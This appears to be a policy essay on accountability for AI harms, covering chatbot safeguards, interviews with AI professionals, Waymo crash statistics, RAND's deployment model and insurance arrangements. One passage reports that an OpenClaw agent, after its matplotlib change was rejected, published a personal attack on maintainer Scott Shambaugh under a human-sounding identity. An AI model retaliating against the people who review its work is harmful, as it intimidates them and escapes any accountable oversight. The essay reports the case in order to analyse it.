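Some of the most useful information came from OpenAI itself. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable during long conversations. Other developers could test their own chatbots for the same weakness. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, then more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

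Both companies also changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but the companies faced other pressures too. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, parents had testified in the Senate, and California had passed a law on them. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its change. Nobody has shown how much each pressure contributed, or whether the changes have prevented any deaths.

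Starting in July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies that run companion chatbots to tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts won't show why a chatbot failed to respond to a warning sign.

### What engineers say

Reporting laws work only if the people who build AI systems know about them and can recognise an incident. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 in technical jobs, 7 in law and 7 who study AI's place in society. Many said accountability gets lost between people. One engineer said that in ordinary software it is clear which line of code caused a problem, but with AI "it is difficult to point the finger at someone". Another imagined a developer excusing himself by saying he was only using someone else's component, much as Boeing might blame a supplier.

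An AI auditing researcher said that start-ups "do not really care" because they know that people mostly watch the large companies and are unlikely to notice a start-up's mistakes. Königs's argument does not account for this low probability of proof. The interviews also showed that some people have never heard of the professional accountability standards written for them, a problem that did not appear in the 15 academic papers Nguyen and colleagues reviewed. A new reporting law could easily remain just as unknown outside the few companies with large legal departments.

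The interviews are better evidence of how these people think than of how common their views are. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and originally interviewed them for a broader project. The interviews also can't show whether engineers who feel unaccountable take less care.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible. Their example is OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an AI agent on their own computer. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had its own blog and accounts under a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the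 online comments he saw took the agent's side.

The researchers asked 20 questions about the case, such as whether anyone could trace the harm to a specific decision, and 17 of the answers showed signs of missing accountability. They chose an unusually autonomous system, so other systems might do better. "Impossible" also seems too strong for much of what they found, since they accept that new rules could change most of these conditions. A requirement to register agents, for example, could have given Shambaugh someone to contact. But no rule can make the agent itself answerable in the way a person is. After it posted an apology, it kept submitting code to other projects.

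## When fewer accidents outweigh what is lost

Researchers have compared how often driverless taxis and human drivers cause harm, and the results so far suggest that the taxis do so less often. Driverless taxis are therefore the best test of the argument that people should use a system that lowers expected harm even if no one answers for the harm that remains. Nobody has measured how often AI agents like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh do harm, or whether people doing the same work would do less.

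### How driverless taxis compare with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In its latest comparison, Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Kind of crash | Fewer than expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% |
| Any injury | 841 | 82% |
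| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 357 | 82% |
| A pedestrian was injured | 87 | 93% |
| A cyclist was injured | 56 | 86% |

Waymo does this research itself and supplies its own mileage. But it publishes the underlying data, journals have reviewed its methods, and the crash counts come from reports it must file under the Standing General Order, so outsiders can check much of the work. The figures for human drivers are less certain because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and Waymo corrects for this with a national estimate that may not fit every city.

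Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles. Human drivers would probably have had only about six fatal crashes over the same distance.

That estimate uses the human crash rate in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had. The margin of error puts the reduction between 60 and 75 percent. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo's cars had only two such crashes, the two rates were about the same.

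The result for cyclists was much less clear. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent higher than human drivers'. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times it. Waymo's own figures cover over five times as many miles and count only crashes with injuries. They show nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. If that holds up, the taxis meet Simpson and Müller's condition that nobody should face a greater risk than before.

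Injuries are lower partly because driverless cars often travel empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) looked at fairly severe crashes from several companies and found that someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless ones and 66 percent of those with human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42 percent of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injuries did.

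Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Waymo describes a study of 25 million driverless miles that it did with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. Property damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower. When the comparison included only people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. All four differences were statistically significant.

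The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so a self-driving car can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Even so, Waymo's taxis have almost certainly prevented many injuries.

### Where the evidence comes from

All of these figures depend on somebody being accountable. The crash counts exist because NHTSA can fine a company that leaves crashes out, and the claims data exist because injured people can demand money from Waymo's insurer. If nobody could make a claim over a fleet's crashes, the fleet would have no claims on record, however many people it hit.

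IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that companies report crashes more fully than ordinary drivers do because breaking the rules is a business risk. An anonymous operator would not face that risk. If its fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, it would have to hide about 82 percent of its injury crashes to look as safe as Waymo, which would be difficult with so many police officers and hospitals involved. But it would have to hide only 40 percent to look 40 percent safer than human drivers, not much more than the share that human drivers fail to report.

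The evidence is already weaker for companies other than Waymo. Because those companies publish little or no mileage, Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The researchers want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised cars. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 automated driving incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but has to rely on estimates of miles driven from the industry's own association. It notes that a full analysis should subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips. That calculation isn't possible for a company that doesn't disclose its mileage.

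Jang avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types. This comparison covers every company, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

Companies also write the crash narratives themselves. Jang had a language model read them and found that its answers tended to reflect the company's point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Some narratives also leave out important facts. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag had opened, at least 20 had a narrative that did not mention it. Jang could detect these problems because the federal form also has fields for specific facts, such as where the cars touched.

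### RAND's case for starting early

The best-known argument for using automated cars before they are nearly perfect comes from *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), for which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled 500 possible futures. The report describes two of them.

In the first scenario, Americans can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars improve with experience and are 90 percent safer by 2035. In the second scenario, regulators keep them off the market until 2040, when they are almost perfect. By 2070, the early start has saved 1.1 million lives and the late start has saved 580,000, so each year of waiting means about 26,000 more deaths on average. Starting early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures.

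RAND paid for the study from donations and its own income. It disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of an automated vehicle company and said that he had no influence on the work.

The first scenario did not happen. In 2020, Waymo had only just opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix. The reasoning still applies to any delay, including one that legislators need to decide who is accountable for the cars. But RAND compared delays of decades, while passing a law on liability or crash reports might take a few years.

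Kalra also cautioned that there was no accepted way to tell whether a particular car was safer than a human driver, and that a public backlash after a single crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than a cautious start would. Cruise later lost its permits after one crash and never recovered, although much of the harm to the company came from concealing part of the crash.

Koopman and Wagner (2020) observe in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that the RAND study assumed everyone knows how safe a car is when it goes on sale. They think a company can reasonably deploy a car while still uncertain how safe it is, provided that its expected safety is acceptable and feedback from the road reliably reduces the uncertainty.

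Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year. Tests suggest that driverless taxis would injure 60, but there is a one in four chance that the tests missed something and the true number is 160. On average the taxis would injure 85 people a year, so they look worth using. If nobody counts the injuries, the city keeps the taxis either way and can expect 850 injuries over ten years. If companies must report them, the city can ban the taxis after one bad year and go back to human drivers, which lowers the expected total by 135, to 715, even if the software never improves.

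### Ten years with and without accountability

Now suppose the tests were right and the taxis injure 60 people in their first year. If nobody learns anything from the crashes, the taxis will injure 600 people over ten years, while human drivers would have injured 1,000.

Suppose also that with an accountable company, reports and repairs cut injuries by 15 percent each year. But it takes the city *d* years to arrange this, and people keep driving in the meantime. The ten-year total is then

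100*d* + 60 × (1 − 0.85^(10 − *d*)) / 0.15.

The first term counts the injuries during the delay. The second adds up the shrinking yearly totals afterwards.

| What the city does | Injuries over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keeps human drivers | 1,000 |
| Starts now without accountability, and the taxis never improve | 600 |
| Starts now without accountability, and the taxis improve by 10% a year | 391 |
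| Starts now with accountability | 321 |
| Waits one year for accountability | 407 |
| Waits two years | 491 |
| Waits three years | 572 |
| Waits four years | 649 |

If the taxis would never improve without accountability, it is worth waiting three years for it but not four.

That assumption is probably too pessimistic. A company that wants passengers has its own reasons to repair faults, and its engineers learn from every mile. If injuries would fall by 10 percent a year anyway, accountability saves only 70 people from injury over the decade. Waiting one year would leave 86 more people injured, so a delay of more than about ten months would injure more people than accountability saves. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much accountability adds to the learning that would happen without it.

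The case for waiting is somewhat stronger over a longer period, because the benefits of faster learning build up. Over 20 years, a one-year delay is worthwhile, with 482 injuries compared with 527 without the delay. But a delay of more than two years is not worthwhile over any period. With no time limit, the unaccountable taxis would injure 600 people in total and the accountable ones 400, while each year of waiting adds 100 injuries.

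The city could also start now and add accountability later. If the taxis improve by 10 percent a year for three years and by 15 percent a year after that, they injure about 361 people over the decade. That is far fewer than if the city waits three years to start, and fewer than if it never adds accountability.

The second step of this plan may never happen. A city can refuse a permit to a company that won't share its data, but removing taxis that thousands of people ride to work will be harder. If the developer is anonymous, the city may have nobody to hold accountable later. The plan is safest if the first permit expires on a fixed date unless the company has met the new conditions.

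Waymo's figures strengthen the case against waiting. If the taxis injured 18 people in their first year instead of 60, they would injure 180 over ten years with no improvement, compared with about 192 if we waited one year for accountability. Even if the taxis never improved without accountability, a delay of more than about ten months would do more harm than good over the decade.

But Waymo reached that level of safety while it could be sued, and the city would know the figure only because the company has to report its crashes. Someone proposing to run unaccountable taxis can't assume they would be as safe.

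### How fast the taxis improve

The example needs a real rate of learning, which is hard to find. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's crash rate fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024. There were only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, so chance could explain the fall.

Waymo's later totals don't settle the question either. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after about 170 million miles, and the same reduction after 271 million. Each figure averages all the miles since the start, so a recent improvement would barely change it. Even if the crash rate had dropped by 15 percent over the last 100 million miles, the overall reduction would have risen only from 82 to about 83 percent. Waymo was also adding new areas, which could hide an improvement in the old ones. Publishing a separate comparison for each year would show any progress more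 clearly.

Neither source could show how much of the learning is due to accountability, because Waymo has been accountable all along. Studies of the effects of legislatures reducing liability don't measure this either. The example's gap of 5 percentage points a year is a guess. The true gap might be close to zero for a company with a reputation to protect and much larger for a little-known start-up.

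Accountability doesn't guarantee learning, either. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record, NHTSA began asking in November 2026 whether the repair had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these cases would not appear in the injury figures. NHTSA could question the repair only because somebody kept reporting the incidents and Waymo was there to answer its questions.

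### What could replace an accountable party

Other institutions can take over some of an accountable party's work, but most of them still need an organisation that someone can compel.

| What is lost | Possible replacement | Does it need an organisation that someone can compel? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to victims | A no-fault fund | Only to collect the money |
| A preserved log | A mandatory recorder in every car | Yes, to install it and keep the data |
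| An investigation | Independent investigators | Partly, because they can test the software themselves but need records to learn who knew what |
| A reason to take care | Safety rules and compulsory insurance | Yes, to hold the licence or buy the policy |
| A repair | A regulator's order, or outside programmers | Yes, unless the code is public and owners install the repair |

Payment is the easiest to replace, because a fund can pay the cyclist even if nobody knows who wrote the software.

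Investigators could learn a good deal without the developer. If they seize one of the taxis, they can drive it past a parked van a thousand times while a dummy cyclist passes behind the van. They would learn that the software loses track of cyclists, and roughly how often, but not whether the developer had seen the fault before launch.

A recorder can save the sensor data even if the developer objects, but an outsider may not be able to decode the software's internal records. A law could require the format of those records to be published, but there would still have to be someone to punish if the published format was wrong.

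Public code makes repair easier because any competent programmer can look for the fault. But volunteers have no duty to look, and somebody still has to persuade every owner to install the new version.

Compulsory insurance probably replaces more of what is lost than any other single measure. If the car's owner must have a policy, the victim can claim from an insurer that can pay, and the insurer has a reason to ask how the software performed in tests. It can refuse to cover software whose developer won't answer. Courts then have an organisation they can compel, though the insurer can't repair the software. It may also charge more without asking any questions, as the insurers of company directors seem to do.

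Insurers can also pay for research that no single company would do, such as the IIHS study. Trout and colleagues propose a similar research body for AI agents, along with a database where insurers would pool what they know about incidents. They also want the government to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymised reporting system modelled on NASA's. As in aviation, the voluntary system would help only if somebody had to act on the warnings.

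Under any of these replacements, the accountable party could be the company that puts the taxi on the road, the owner or the importer, rather than the developer. In the worked example, a city might need years to settle what software developers owe to strangers, but only a few months to require that every taxi have a named operator and an insurance policy. With a delay that short, the city would mostly avoid having to choose between safer roads and accountability.

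### Rare disasters

The comparison so far has covered many small harms, which people can count and learn from. It can badly mislead when a system might also cause a rare disaster.

Suppose the taxis injure 60 people a year and human drivers injure 100, as before. But each year there is also a 1 percent chance that an attacker takes over the whole fleet and injures 10,000 people. That adds 100 expected injuries a year, so the taxis cause 160 expected injuries against 100 for human drivers. Yet there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without such an attack, and the city's records will then show only an improvement.

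If the yearly chance of an attack were 0.1 percent instead, the taxis would cause 70 expected injuries a year, fewer than human drivers. The chance of ten years without an attack would then be 99 percent. Such a decade is likely in both cases, so the city could learn almost nothing from it about which case it is in.

Liability does little here, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns, as they did for the start-up with $4 million. Learning from the event also comes too late for the people it injures. Accountability therefore has to work before anyone is hurt, through inspection and the power to stop a system.

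Ordinary insurance has trouble with such losses as well, because they hit many customers at once. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind over 80 percent of AI deployments, so a fault in one model could cause thousands of claims in the same week. They advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at these suppliers for now, which may be prudent for the insurers but leaves the worst losses uninsured. The damage could also spread if insurers suddenly withdrew, as they did from terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues think a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output.

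For these risks they suggest several arrangements:

- The developers of the most capable models could own an insurer together and share one another's losses.
- Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens.
- The government could promise to pay losses above a certain amount.

The first arrangement also gives developers a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. It would work less well if a single disaster bankrupted all of them. A government promise makes payment more certain, but if developers get it for free, they have no more reason to prevent the worst case than before. The government could charge each developer a fee that depends on its test results, although there would be few past losses to base the fee on.

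People can still learn about a disaster before it happens if they record the individual failures that would combine to cause it. Suppose an attacker can take over the taxis only on a day when two separate safeguards both fail, and each fails on one day in 200. Both would fail on the same day about once every 110 years, roughly the 1 percent yearly chance in the example. But each would fail almost twice a year, so within a few years the company would have recorded enough failures to estimate the risk and reduce it.

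This calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated. If a single faulty update can disable both safeguards, the disaster is much more likely than one would estimate from the records, and an outside engineer would have to examine the design to discover this. When a safeguard fails harmlessly, nobody has an injury to sue over and there is no crash to report under the Standing General Order. Unless a law requires the company to record and disclose such failures, outsiders will probably hear of them only after the disaster.
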